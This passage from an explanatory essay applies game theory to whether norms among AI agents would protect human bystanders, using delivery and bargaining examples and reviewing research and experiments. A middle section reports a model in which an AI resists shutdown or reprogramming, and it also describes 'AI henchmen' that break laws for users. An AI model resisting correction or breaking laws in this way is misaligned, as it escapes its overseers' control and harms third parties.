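The reply also concedes that the powerful may protect the powerless if they care enough. Human safety would then depend on what AIs care about, which their developers can influence through training. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in the book that nobody knows how to do this reliably. Even if developers partly succeed, a little concern may not be enough. In the delivery example, the depot became the better meeting place for the agents only once they weighted the residents' welfare at more than a fifth of their own.

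## The case that either outcome is possible and design decides

Barnett expects the norms of AI agents to cover humans, while Soares and Yudkowsky expect them to exclude humans. A third view is that a population of agents could sustain either kind of norm indefinitely. The outcome would then depend on how the population starts and on the rewards and penalties people set for it. Two results in game theory support this view, one about agents who look ahead and one about groups whose members punish one another.

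### Why repeated dealings can support almost any rule

An agent that keeps meeting the same partners has to consider how they will respond to what it does today. Suppose it gains 3 a round from their cooperation, and they expect it to follow a rule that reduces that gain by 2. If it follows the rule, it earns 1 a round. If it breaks the rule, it earns 3 once and then nothing, because they stop dealing with it. Let *d* be the value today of one unit earned next round. Following the rule is worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total, which is more than 3 whenever *d* is above two thirds. A sufficiently patient agent will therefore follow the rule, and the calculation is the same whether the rule is to keep noise away from the residents or to dump rubbish on them.

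The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, begin with each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. If the players are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than her minimax payoff can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the classic proof, everyone follows the agreed pattern until someone departs from it, and the others then hold that player to her minimax payoff forever.

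Punishing someone forever may hurt the punishers too, in which case they would rather not do it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, players therefore punish for a limited time and also punish anyone who fails to carry out a punishment. The proof covers every two-player game, but for larger groups it needs a technical condition that lets the group reward members for having punished.

The minimax sets a minimum payoff for each player, but it does little for outsiders. In the delivery game, the lowest payoff one company can force on the other is about 2.9 a round, by choosing the street at random five times in twelve, so no lasting arrangement can leave either company with less. The residents have no move to defend themselves, so their minimum is the worst the companies can do to them, which is −6.

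The theorem also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If agents play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they have no reason to cooperate in the final round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance that players are irrational in the right way restores the full range of outcomes when the game is long. But many AI agents run for one task and never meet again. Repetition will affect them only if something connects one task to the next, such as an owner who stays in business or a shared record of conduct.

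### Cooperation "or anything else"

The second result holds even if agents don't plan ahead. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied what they called moralistic strategies, in which an agent cooperates, punishes those who don't, and punishes those who fail to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, these strategies can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once they are common, a rare alternative can't spread. The anthropologist Cronk (1994), in *Evolutionary Theories of Morality and the Manipulative Use of Signals*, explains that by the same argument, moralistic strategies can stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it helps anyone.

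Suppose ten agents share a rule, and following it lowers each agent's payoff by 2. If one breaks the rule, each of the other nine fines it 0.5, so it saves 2 but loses 4.5. Suppose also that imposing a fine lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.2. A member who doesn't fine the violator saves that 0.2, but loses 4 if the eight remaining members fine it for failing to punish. These figures are the same whether the rule is to spare outsiders or to rob them.

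Whether the rule takes hold and lasts depends heavily on how many members punish at the start. If only four of the nine punish, the fines total 2, which is no more than the violator saves. At least five must punish for the rule to work, so a group that begins with one or two punishers will probably never establish it, while one that begins with nine can keep it for a long time.

The example does leave out an advantage of robbery. Following "Rob outsiders" leaves an agent 2 worse off only if robbing is more trouble than the loot is worth. When the loot is valuable, agents will rob without any threat of fines, and only the rule to spare outsiders will need enforcing. Both rules can last, but the protective one will often need more enforcement.

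Boyd later doubted that people punish in such long chains. In *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001), Henrich and Boyd ask whether anyone really punishes people for failing to punish non-punishers, and remark that the endless version "seems like a mathematical trick". Without an endless chain, though, punishment tends to decay, because members who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others do slightly better than those who punish, and the rest copy them.

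Henrich and Boyd's solution is that people copy the majority as well as the successful. When nearly everyone follows the rule, punishers rarely have to act, so people gain very little by avoiding punishing, and a slight tendency to copy the majority can outweigh that gain. In their model, this tendency has to be roughly the rate of mistaken violations times the punisher's loss, divided by the loss to the person punished. If agents break the rule by mistake 5% of the time, and the other figures are those above, conformity needs only about 2% of the weight in what people copy. Without punishment, it would need more than half the weight. AI agents may not share the human tendency to conform, but a developer could train every copy of a model to punish violators, and then no copy would try to avoid punishing.

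Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a rule that left them worse off. Subjects in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.2 to every member, so the group got back only 0.8 of each unit and would have done best to contribute nothing. Members contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish one another and 3.4 when they could. With punishment, each earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment. Most of the punishment came from high contributors and fell on low ones. In a second experiment, more than half of the subjects rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate.

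This is good evidence that punishment can sustain a harmful norm. It is weaker evidence that punishment can sustain "anything else", because the subjects probably learned from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps, that people ought to contribute. They were not made to enforce an arbitrary rule, and the people they hurt were members of their own group. If AI agents resemble these subjects, the norms the agents enforce will depend heavily on the ideas they start with.

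### Ways to steer the outcome

The most direct proposal is to charge agents for the harm they do to outsiders. The outsiders' loss then becomes part of the agents' own payoffs, so agents that adapt to their payoffs will respond even if they don't care about the people they harm. In the delivery game, a charge of more than 2 per agent for each street handover would give the depot convention the higher payoff. But somebody has to detect the harm, and if the city catches only one street handover in five, the charge has to be above 10 to have the same effect.

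Another problem with fines is that AI agents today own nothing, so their owners have to pay. A fine will then change an agent's behaviour only if its owner retrains or replaces it in response. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Their main reason, which Barnett also gives, is that an AI with something to lose has less reason to rebel. They develop this argument in a formal model with two players, "humans" and "AIs".

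They model the present legal situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If a company could have an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80%, it will want to switch off or reprogram one whose goals overlap by only 40%. A capable AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and governments would take the company's side. Each player then does better by permanently disabling the other, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

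Salib and Goldstein argue that some obvious remedies would fail. Threatening AIs with penalties would add little, because they already expect to be shut down. If humans promised never to shut them down, AIs would have no reason to believe the promise would survive as they grew more capable. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after a breach.

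Ordinary trade is different because it happens in small steps and both sides gain from each one. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it likes. As in the folk theorem, future deals can be worth more to each side than anything it could seize today. Once AIs own property, courts can also take it away, so AIs would have some reason to meet their legal duties.

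The argument covers AIs that could fight humans but could not reliably win. Salib and Goldstein accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. They think such a system could be further off than people expect, because even an AI that is better than humans at everything may prefer to spend its time on its most valuable work and pay humans for the rest. Treating "humans" as one player also obscures the difference between trading partners and bystanders. A company that sells computing power to an AI is protected by that trade, but the residents sell nothing, so they would depend on being able to sue.

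*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes building the restraint into the agent itself. Its agents would serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. The article contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it suits their users, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. The case for law-following agents is strongest in government work, where officials are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of liability is weak.

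Human law already protects people from the dealings of strangers, and agents that follow the law would extend that protection to deals made entirely between AIs. Unlike a fine, this would work even when nobody was watching. But the agents would protect outsiders only as far as the law does. If the city has never banned handovers in residential streets, a law-abiding agent can keep making them there.

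Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, doubts that any fixed list of laws or values will be enough, because people constantly revise their norms and work out case by case what those norms require. With the political scientist Barry Weingast, she has modelled how self-interested agents come to punish the same things. The agents need an institution that classifies conduct as acceptable or not, and is clear, stable and impartial enough for each agent to predict what the others will punish. It can be as informal as a discussion around a campfire or as formal as a court. When a trusted institution changes a classification, people change what they punish, and the rest of the system stays intact.

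Hadfield wants developers to build agents that can detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. The agents should also have incentives to help enforce the norms, and people should build institutions that AIs can consult at their own speed. In the group of ten, the agents would then look up what to fine, and a ruling could make the nine who enforce robbing the residents protect them instead. That would be far easier than waiting for a new norm to spread from one or two dissenters. But an institution could just as well rule that agents may rob outsiders. Hadfield's answer is democratic institutions, which the members of a society control, so the residents would need to count as members.

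People could also change what earns an agent a good reputation. In the usual model, a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help a recipient, and onlookers then rate the donor as good or bad. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) compares four rules for rating the donor. The table gives the donor's new rating under each rule.

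| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

A human whom the agents rate as good has some protection under all four rules. But agents might rate her as bad, perhaps because she can't do the favours that earn agents their ratings. Image score is then the only rule under which an agent must help her to keep its own good rating. Under stern judging, an agent would improve its rating by turning her away. Anyone who wants reputation to protect outsiders therefore has to decide how agents rate outsiders as well as one another, for instance by having them treat every human as good.

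Pires and Santos studied how disagreements multiply when agents keep their opinions of one another private. An agent refuses to help someone it considers bad, and an onlooker who considers that person good then thinks worse of the agent. In their model, a single artificial agent with a fixed strategy reduced these disagreements, even though the others rarely interacted with it. Cooperation rose under most of the rules. Han and colleagues describe similar models in which a few agents that cooperate whatever the others do can stabilise cooperation, depending on how strongly agents favour high earners when choosing whom to copy. A small number of designed agents might therefore shift a norm. The models include no one outside the game, however, so they don't show whether agents would judge one another on how they treat outsiders.

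### When dropping the rule pays

Some agents or developers could earn more by dropping a protective rule. Whether the rule survives depends largely on whether enforcers can punish those who drop it.

Suppose each of the ten agents would earn 10 a round without the rule, but earns 8 while it spares outsiders. If one starts robbing them, it earns 10 but its neighbours fine it 4.5, leaving it with 5.5, so no agent in the group gains by breaking the rule. Now suppose another developer launches a separate population that never had the rule. Its agents earn 10 and nobody fines them. If each population grows in proportion to its earnings, the ratio of newcomers to original agents rises by a quarter every round. The newcomers could start as 1% of all agents and be in the majority after 21 rounds, even if no agent in the original population ever broke the rule.

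Some anthropologists believe that this sort of competition shaped human norms. Henrich and Boyd suggest that once cooperation is stable in one group, it can spread to others because that group does well. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the evidence, lists warfare and irrigation management among the large cooperative ventures that this process might explain. But as Hendrycks argues about group selection, such competition will favour protecting outsiders only if doing so somehow benefits the group.

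AI developers may face similar competition. *Law-Following AI* concedes that there may by default be a market for AI henchmen, agents that break the law for their users when they can get away with it, because some users will prefer them. Developers that refuse to build such agents would lose those customers, and Hendrycks expects competitive pressure to push companies toward building them.

The main reply to this objection is to extend the punishment to the newcomers. *Law-Following AI* suggests that in high-stakes settings a developer should have to show that an agent follows the law before anyone may deploy it. It also considers nullification rules, which would deny legal effect to what henchmen do, and technical barriers that would keep them off large computing systems. In the example, the newcomers' advantage disappears if such measures reduce each newcomer's payoff by more than 2 a round.

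Agents could do some of this themselves by refusing to trade with anyone who robs outsiders. If the newcomers who do so are 1% of the population, a boycott would leave them almost no one to trade with. Once they are half, they can trade among themselves, so the boycott has to start early. It will also fail if the newcomers never needed the others' business. A rule protecting outsiders is more likely to last if following it reduces earnings only slightly, because competition then works slowly against it.

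Regulators face competition as well. A country that admits henchmen may attract business from one that bans them, and no authority above the countries can fine it. Even within one country, as Hadfield stresses, the law works only if police, prosecutors and judges choose to enforce it, and they have their own incentives. So the reply moves the problem to officials, whose own norms must be strong enough to withstand the pressure. That is still an improvement if the officials answer to voters who include the residents, since neither delivery company does.

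People who don't want outsiders protected can use the same tools. Han and colleagues point out that artificial agents may act together on behalf of owners with competing interests. A delivery company could use a few stubborn agents to establish the street as the meeting place as easily as the city could use them to establish the depot. If the company moves first, the city will have to overturn a practice that thousands of agents may already be enforcing by punishing one another for abandoning it.

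## Does the choice between conventions register harm to bystanders?

The delivery agents could settle on either the street or the depot as a lasting meeting place, and the choice matters a great deal to the residents. Game theory's two standard ways of predicting the choice, risk dominance and stochastic stability, use only the agents' payoffs, so the prediction is the same no matter how badly the residents are harmed. The prediction can change if the agents care about the residents or if the city charges them for the harm. But it takes much more concern, or a much higher charge, to dislodge a harmful convention that is already in place.

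### The safer bet

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed comparing two equilibria by how much each player would lose by being the only one to switch away. An insider who alone switches away from H drops from 7 to 0, and one who alone switches away from L drops from 5 to 0. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 49 for H and 25 for L. H has the larger product, so it is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is always the better choice for an agent who thinks its partner is equally likely to go either way. Such an agent can expect 3.5 from the street and 2.5 from the depot.

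H is also the more profitable match, but the safer bet and the more profitable match can differ. Suppose the depot installs lockers, so that a van that turns up there alone can still leave its parcels and earn 4. An unsure agent now expects 4.5 from the depot, the average of 5 and 4, and still only 3.5 from the street. L has become risk-dominant, and H will spread only if more than 5/8 of the insiders start with it. The residents are more likely to get some quiet, although nobody installed the lockers for their sake. (Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players would choose the more profitable match in such a case. Harsanyi later changed his mind and put risk dominance first.)

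### Counting deviations

Risk dominance describes one uncertain agent, while stochastic stability describes a population over a long time. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed stochastic stability in 1990. Young applied it to conventions in 1993, as did Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton 2018) defines it for a population whose members usually follow some rule of choice but deviate from it with a small frequency ε. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it stays above zero as ε shrinks towards zero.

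Finding the stable convention is mostly a matter of counting how many agents must stray at once to move the group from one convention to the other. In each round, each of ten insiders looks at what all ten did last time and makes the choice that does best against that mix, except that with probability ε it makes the other choice. If everyone is meeting at the depot and four agents stray to the street in the same round, the street's share is 40%. That is below 5/12, or about 42%, so the depot is still the better choice and the group returns to it. If five stray, the street's share is 50% and the whole group moves there. For the group to move back, the depot's share must exceed 7/12, or about 58%, so six agents must stray at once.

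| Chance that an agent deviates in a round | Average wait at L before moving to H | Average wait at H before moving to L | Long-run share of time at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 rounds | 6,800 rounds | 92% |
| 1% | 41 million rounds | 4.9 billion rounds | 99.2% |

One extra deviation makes such a large difference because each deviation is rare, so six at once are much rarer than five. As ε falls, the share of time at H approaches 100%, so only H is stochastically stable. The gap is wider in a larger population. With 100 insiders, leaving L takes 42 simultaneous deviations and leaving H takes 59.

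Like the 5/12 boundary, these counts don't depend on the outsider's payoff, *z*, so bystanders can also gain by luck. If the street were an empty industrial lane and the depot stood next to a school, the agents would still settle on the street, and the school would avoid the noise.

How often the insiders' preferred convention is also good for bystanders depends on why it is profitable. A shorter route saves fuel and produces less exhaust, so the people along it gain too. But many practices are profitable because somebody else bears part of the loss, as when night deliveries avoid traffic but wake the neighbours. Where profits come from shifting losses onto bystanders, selection will tend to favour the harmful convention, even though the harm plays no part in the selection.

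### When insiders care

Suppose insiders give the residents' payoff a weight *w*. With *z* at −6, a match on H is worth 7 − 6*w* to them and a match on L is worth 5 + 4*w*, so L is the safer choice once *w* is above 0.2.

A modest concern for outsiders can therefore reverse the prediction. If agents give outsiders a weight of one half, a match on H is worth 4 and a match on L is worth 7. In a group of ten, the rest will follow once four agents deviate to the depot, but seven must deviate to the street before the rest go back. If each agent deviates 10% of the time, the group will leave the street after about 80 rounds on average and then stay at the depot for about 110,000.

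But each agent has a strong reason not to move first. If everyone else is meeting in the street, an agent gets 7 − 6*w* by joining them and 0 by driving to the depot alone. It will leave only if *w* is above 7/6, which means caring more about the residents than about itself. At any weight between 0.2 and 7/6, every agent would rather they all met at the depot, yet none will move there alone.

Ten agents escape this trap fairly soon by accident. A hundred agents with a weight of one half escape only when at least 37 of them deviate in the same round. If each agent deviates 10% of the time and they play one round a second, that takes nearly 60,000 years on average.

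More severe harm lowers both thresholds but doesn't close the gap between them.

| Outsider's payoff under H | L is the safer bet once *w* exceeds | An agent leaves H alone once *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| −16 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| −60 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

However large the harm, an agent must care more than three and a half times as much about bystanders to abandon H on its own as it must for L to be the safer choice. So good values may be enough to steer a new population away from a harmful convention, but not enough to make an established population give one up.

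Agents could also escape the convention by agreement. If 37 of the hundred switched together, the other 63 would do better by following them. The 37 would earn less until the others followed, so they would have to trust that the others would notice and respond.

### Charging for the match or for the choice

A charge can replace concern for bystanders, but its effect depends on what triggers it. If the city charges each agent *t* for every handover in the street, L becomes the safer choice once *t* exceeds 2, because 7 − *t* is then less than 5.

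Suppose the city instead charges any agent that drives to the street for a handover, whether or not the other van turns up. An unsure agent then expects 3.5 − *t* from the street and 2.5 from the depot, so it prefers the depot once *t* is above 1. Half the charge is enough because an agent also pays when it goes to the street and finds nobody there, which makes H riskier.

Neither charge would move agents that already meet in the street. Each of them gets 7 − *t* by going there as usual and 0 by going to the depot alone, so *t* must exceed 7 under both schemes to make them switch. The city could charge more than 7 until the agents had moved, then reduce the charge for choosing the street to just above 1. If it abolished the charge, agents might keep meeting at the depot for a long time out of habit, but chance deviations would again favour the street.

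### What people do in the insiders' place

The theory doesn't specify how much weight real decision-makers give to bystanders. Bland and Nikiforakis had people play a series of one-shot games with the payoffs of the delivery game, and varied *z* between games so that moving from L to H sometimes harmed the outsider and sometimes helped her.

The subjects also did a simpler task, choosing between the payoffs of the two matches without having to coordinate with anyone. Their choices give a rough measure of *w*. When *z* is −8, choosing the L payoffs means giving up 2 to spare the outsider a loss of 12. Leaving aside any concern for the other insider, who also loses 2, only a person whose *w* is above one sixth would choose them. According to Bradley, 20% of the subjects chose the L payoffs.

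In the published 2015 paper, the size and sign of the externality significantly affected what people chose in the game. People were more willing to give up money to avoid a large harm to the outsider than to avoid a small harm or provide a large benefit. But many people, including some who had been generous in the simpler task, still seemed to ignore large harms.

The earlier working paper, *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2013), was more pessimistic. It reported that externalities had only a limited effect and that a large majority would accept a small gain at the outsider's expense. The two summaries are compatible, because an effect can be statistically significant without changing what most people do. But anyone who read only the earlier one would conclude that harm to bystanders hardly affects people's choices, while the later one shows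 that severe harm does change some people's choices.

The theory can explain why generous people acted selfishly in the game. When *z* is −8, someone with a weight of one half values a match on L at 7 and a match on H at 3, so she will choose L only if she thinks her partner has at least a 30% chance of doing so. If she expects only the generous 20% to choose L, she does better with H. She may care a good deal about the outsider but expect to achieve nothing by choosing L alone.

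If insiders are unsure about their partners, talking should help. Bradley tested this with 90 students in Abu Dhabi, a third of whom played outsiders, with *z* at −6. In some groups, both insiders wrote a message about what they meant to do, and the computer delivered one of them at random. Half of the insiders played L in the groups without messages, compared with 48% in the groups with them.

The messages helped people coordinate, since 90% of those who received one did what it proposed. But recipients followed proposals to play H as readily as proposals to play L. Many who followed the H proposals had preferred the L payoffs in the simpler task, and some of the kinder subjects proposed H themselves. The experiment was small, and the students were unusually kind: 48% chose the L payoffs in the simpler task. Bradley points out that many of them probably knew one another, because the university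 was very small.

A larger experiment, reported in *Gender, beliefs, and coordination with externalities* (Cason, Gangadharan and Grossman, 2022), put three insiders and one outsider in each group and let the insiders chat for 60 seconds before each choice. If all three insiders chose the harmful option, they got 7 each and the outsider got −16. If all three chose the kind option, they got 5 each and the outsider got 4. If their choices differed, everyone got nothing.

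The groups of three insiders reached agreement in 604 of 624 decisions and spared the outsider in 300. The members' own preferences mattered most. Groups spared the outsider 93% of the time when all three insiders had chosen the kind payoffs in a separate task without coordination, and 10% of the time when none had. The study was mainly about gender, and groups with more women were somewhat kinder once the researchers controlled for these preferences, but the preferences had a much larger effect.

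Overall, these subjects were about as kind in the game as in the separate task, unlike those of Bland and Nikiforakis. The chat may be the reason, because kind people could find out that their partners were kind too. But every group had the chat, and the harm was larger than in Bradley's experiment, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the chat was the reason.

Some preliminary sessions suggest that a fixed weight doesn't fully describe how people care about outsiders. The kind option again took 2 from each insider and gave the outsider 20 more, but in these sessions it raised the outsider from 4 to 24, or from −4 to 16. A person with a fixed weight would choose the same way in all these cases, but only 16% of insiders chose the kind option in these sessions, compared with 45% in the separate task of the main experiment. People seem much more willing to rescue a bystander from a loss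 than to make her richer than they are.

Cason and colleagues use a model that fits this pattern, in which people dislike being better off than others and dislike being worse off at least as much. The model produces the same kind of trap as a fixed weight. An insider prefers the kind outcome to the harmful one if her dislike of being better off is above 3/11 (about 0.27), but she prefers a mismatch to the harmful outcome only if it is above 21/23 (about 0.91). One common estimate from other experiments puts 40% of people at 0.6 and nobody higher. On that estimate, 40% of insiders would prefer the kind outcome, but none would abandon a harmful convention alone.

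These experiments show how people choose before a convention exists. Cason and colleagues' subjects, for instance, played twelve rounds but didn't learn the results until the end. What would happen later depends on how people learn. Without messages, half of Bradley's insiders played H, which is above the boundary of 5/12. If they had then copied whoever earned more money, H would have taken over, even though nearly half of them would have preferred L.

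### How long is the long run?

A large population that mixes freely can take far too long to reach the stochastically stable convention for it to matter. A hundred insiders who give the residents no weight need 42 simultaneous deviations to move from the depot to the street. If each insider deviates 10% of the time and they play one round a second, the average wait is about 430 million years. At a thousand rounds a second, it would still be about 430,000 years.

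In such a population, the outcome depends on the starting convention. A developer who ships agents with the depot as the default meeting place could protect the residents for as long as anyone uses those agents, but in the group of ten the same default would last about ten minutes.

The wait can also be short in a large population if each agent deals only with its neighbours. In a ring of a hundred agents, for example, each agent meets the two beside it. An agent with one neighbour at each meeting place earns 7 from going to the street and 5 from the depot, so it goes to the street. If two adjacent agents stray to the street, their neighbours follow, then the next ones along, and the whole ring has moved in about 50 rounds. A patch of agents at the depot shrinks from its edges in the same way. At a deviation rate of 10%, adjacent agents will stray together about once a round, so the harmful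 convention arrives almost immediately.

Dealing locally helps the residents just as much if the agents care about them. If agents give the residents a weight of one half, an agent with one neighbour at the street and one at the depot prefers the depot. Two adjacent agents can therefore start a move away from the street, whereas it took 37 of the hundred freely mixing agents. Agents that deal with a few regular partners are thus much less likely to stay trapped in a convention they all dislike.

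The shape of the network affects how quickly a convention takes hold more than which one does. Newton describes a 2010 result by Marcin Peski that, on any network, if a choice is risk-dominant, a population in which everyone makes it is stochastically stable. The result holds whether all deviations are equally likely or agents make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them. In the delivery game, the second assumption makes H even harder to leave, since an agent who switches while the others stay loses 7 by leaving H, compared with 5 by leaving L.

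Newton cites several experiments in which people's deviations were partly deliberate. An insider at the depot may try the street hoping that others will follow, because they would all earn more there. Insiders in the street have no such reason to try the depot unless they care about the residents or somebody pays them to. Deliberate deviations by selfish agents will therefore usually favour H.

How agents learn also matters. With lockers at the depot, L was the safer choice, and agents that chose the best reply would tend to settle on it, but agents that copy the top earner may not. If two of them stray to the street and happen to meet, they earn 7, while everyone at the depot earns at most 5. The others then copy them, and the residents lose the protection that the lockers gave them.

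Real populations will contain agents that learn in different ways. Some may choose best replies, others may copy, and others may act in coalitions. Newton proves that if each agent's rule leans towards the same convention, in a precisely defined sense, that convention is stochastically stable however the rules are mixed. A regulator who wanted agents to settle on the depot could therefore test each kind of agent separately, without predicting how they would all behave together. But the theorem doesn't apply if some kinds lean towards the street.

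All the waiting times above assume that agents deviate independently, but copies of one AI model often won't. An update to a shared model could send 42 of the hundred agents to the street at once, or 59 to the depot, even if no agent gave the residents any weight. Independent deviations would then take about 430 million years to undo the move to the depot, but another update could undo it the next day.

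## Do weak parties who can bargain get fair terms?

The residents in the delivery example have no say in the outcome, but a freelancer who bargains with a platform's agent can refuse any deal. That gives her some influence over the terms that become customary, but perhaps not enough to get a decent share.

The usual model of such bargaining is the Nash demand game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash's work in the early 1950s. Two parties have 10 units to divide, and each demands a share. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. If they add up to more, the deal fails and each gets only a fallback amount, which is zero in the simplest version. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, whether or not the split is even. For example, if one party always demands 9, the other can't do better than to demand 1.

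When everyone belongs to one population, people usually end up demanding 5 of 10 units. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor 2022), a survey of this research, explains that every deal succeeds if everyone demands 5. A mixture of people who demand 4 and people who demand 6 can also persist, but it wastes a lot, because two people who demand 6 get nothing and two who demand 4 leave 2 units unclaimed. Two groups that can recognize each other can avoid this waste if one always demands 6 from the other and the other always demands 4. Every deal between them then succeeds, and nobody gains by changing her demand alone. Humans and AIs could easily be two such groups.

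### Random experiments favour even terms

The most encouraging result for weaker parties comes from Peyton Young. His *Conventional Contracts* (1998) studies contracts that each side expects the other to insist on because they are customary, and finds that efficient and fairly even ones tend to prevail in the long run.

An earlier working paper, Young (1996), *Social Coordination and Social Change*, sets out the model. Members of equally large classes meet at random, and each names a contract. If they name the same one, they get its payoffs, and otherwise they get nothing. People mostly choose the contract that would do best against what the other side named last time. Sometimes they stick to their old choice out of habit, and occasionally they name a contract at random.

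A side's satisfaction is its gain from a contract divided by the most it could gain from any contract on offer. If random choices are rare, the population will spend nearly all its time at an efficient contract, meaning that no other would be better for everyone. The less satisfied side under that contract will also be roughly as satisfied as the less satisfied side could be under any contract.

Young's example is property in marriage. A sole owner gets 5 and the spouse gets 1, while joint owners get 3 each. If the custom is that men own everything, women do better to insist on joint ownership once more than a quarter of men propose it. If the custom is joint ownership, women do better to demand sole ownership only once more than three eighths of men would concede it. Joint ownership therefore takes more experiments to displace. A side that gets very little has little to lose by trying something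 else, so a few surprising offers are enough to change its behaviour.

"Even" here is relative to what each side could get without a deal. Suppose the platform can earn 4 without the freelancer, and she can earn nothing without it. Each could gain at most 6 from a deal, so they are equally satisfied when each gains 3. The platform then gets 7 and she gets 3. Young's process would do nothing about her poor alternatives.

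Some field evidence suggests that custom sets terms in this way. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, predicted that contract terms would be nearly uniform within local areas and change abruptly at their borders, and they found considerable support for this in Illinois farming. The customs roughly followed average economic conditions in each region but masked a lot of variation within it. The study gives stronger evidence that customs exist than that they are fair.

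The theory also has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it relies on random experiments. In the marriage example, male ownership ends because enough men propose an arrangement that would leave them worse off. Second, it describes the very long run, so in a large population the first terms to form may be the only ones anyone now alive will see.

### Adapting sooner can mean settling for less

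In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a driver can win by visibly throwing her steering wheel out of the window, because then only the other driver can still swerve. In 2003 the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann found something similar in evolution. When two species benefit from dealing with each other, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the better terms. They called this the Red King effect.

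Bruner (2019), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, showed that unfair terms can also arise between social groups that differ only in size. Members of the small group often meet members of the large group, who rarely meet them. The small group therefore learns faster how to deal with the large one, and this faster learning can put the small group at a disadvantage.

Suppose each side at first faces an even mixture of low, middle and high demands. The table shows the average payoff from each demand in two versions of the game.

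| Possible demands | Low demand earns | Middle demand earns | High demand earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

In the first version, a demand of 4 always succeeds, a demand of 5 succeeds two times in three, and a demand of 6 succeeds one time in three. Both groups therefore have reason to start asking for 4, but the faster group does so sooner. Once more than 71% of its members ask for 4, with the rest divided evenly between 5 and 6, the slower group does best by demanding 6. Without anyone having to be prejudiced, the slower group learns to demand 6, and the faster group then can't do better than 4.

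When Bruner simulated this game with groups of equal size, nearly 60% of runs ended in an even split, and the rest favoured each group equally often. When the minority was 1% of the population, it ended up with 4 in about 62% of runs and with 6 in fewer than 7%.

In the second version, the low demand is the worst of the three, so quick learners abandon it. Some of them learn to demand 8 while some members of the slower group still accept 2, so learning quickly becomes an advantage. By this calculation, the high demand does better than the low one when the low demand is below 2.5. This is consistent with the simulations in O'Connor (2017), *The Cultural Red King Effect*, where the effect reversed when the low demand was 1 or 2 but not when it was 3. The reversed effect was also weaker, because most runs of those games ended with both groups demanding 5.

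The reversal doesn't always happen, though. O'Connor also ran simulations in which each extra unit was worth less to an agent than the one before, and the small group was once more at a disadvantage. With her formula, demands of 2, 5 and 8 are worth about 3.3, 3.6 and 2.2 on average, so asking for 2 is again better than asking for 8. A freelancer who needs this month's rent will probably bargain like this, while a platform with thousands of negotiations can lose some of them without much harm.

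Agents' opening demands also affect the outcome. In a version with demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90% of the population, the share of runs in which the majority ended up with 7 rose from 20% to about 85% as agents became more inclined to open with the high demand towards strangers from the other group. Force may also favour the majority. Amadae and Watts (2022) modelled coercive bargaining in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* and found that majorities have the advantage when conflict is severe.

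Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in 14 trials. Each trial had a group of six and a group of two, and each person bargained only with members of the other group. Over 100 rounds, small-group members played every round, while large-group members played about a third of them. Nobody knew there were groups. In the first 20 rounds, both groups chose the low demand about equally often. In the last 20, the small group chose it 69% of the time and the large group 50%.

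The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive. The small group made more low demands in nine of the 14 trials. The experimenters let players demand only 4 or 6, leaving out 5 because people in laboratories are so strongly drawn to even splits. The effect may therefore be smaller where an even split is possible.

*The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (2022) is more critical of these models. It argues that they get little support from their resemblance to society or from experiments, and not much more when treated only as accounts of how discrimination could arise. They may resemble AI agents more closely, since developers can at least look up how their agents learn.

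### Who would adapt to whom?

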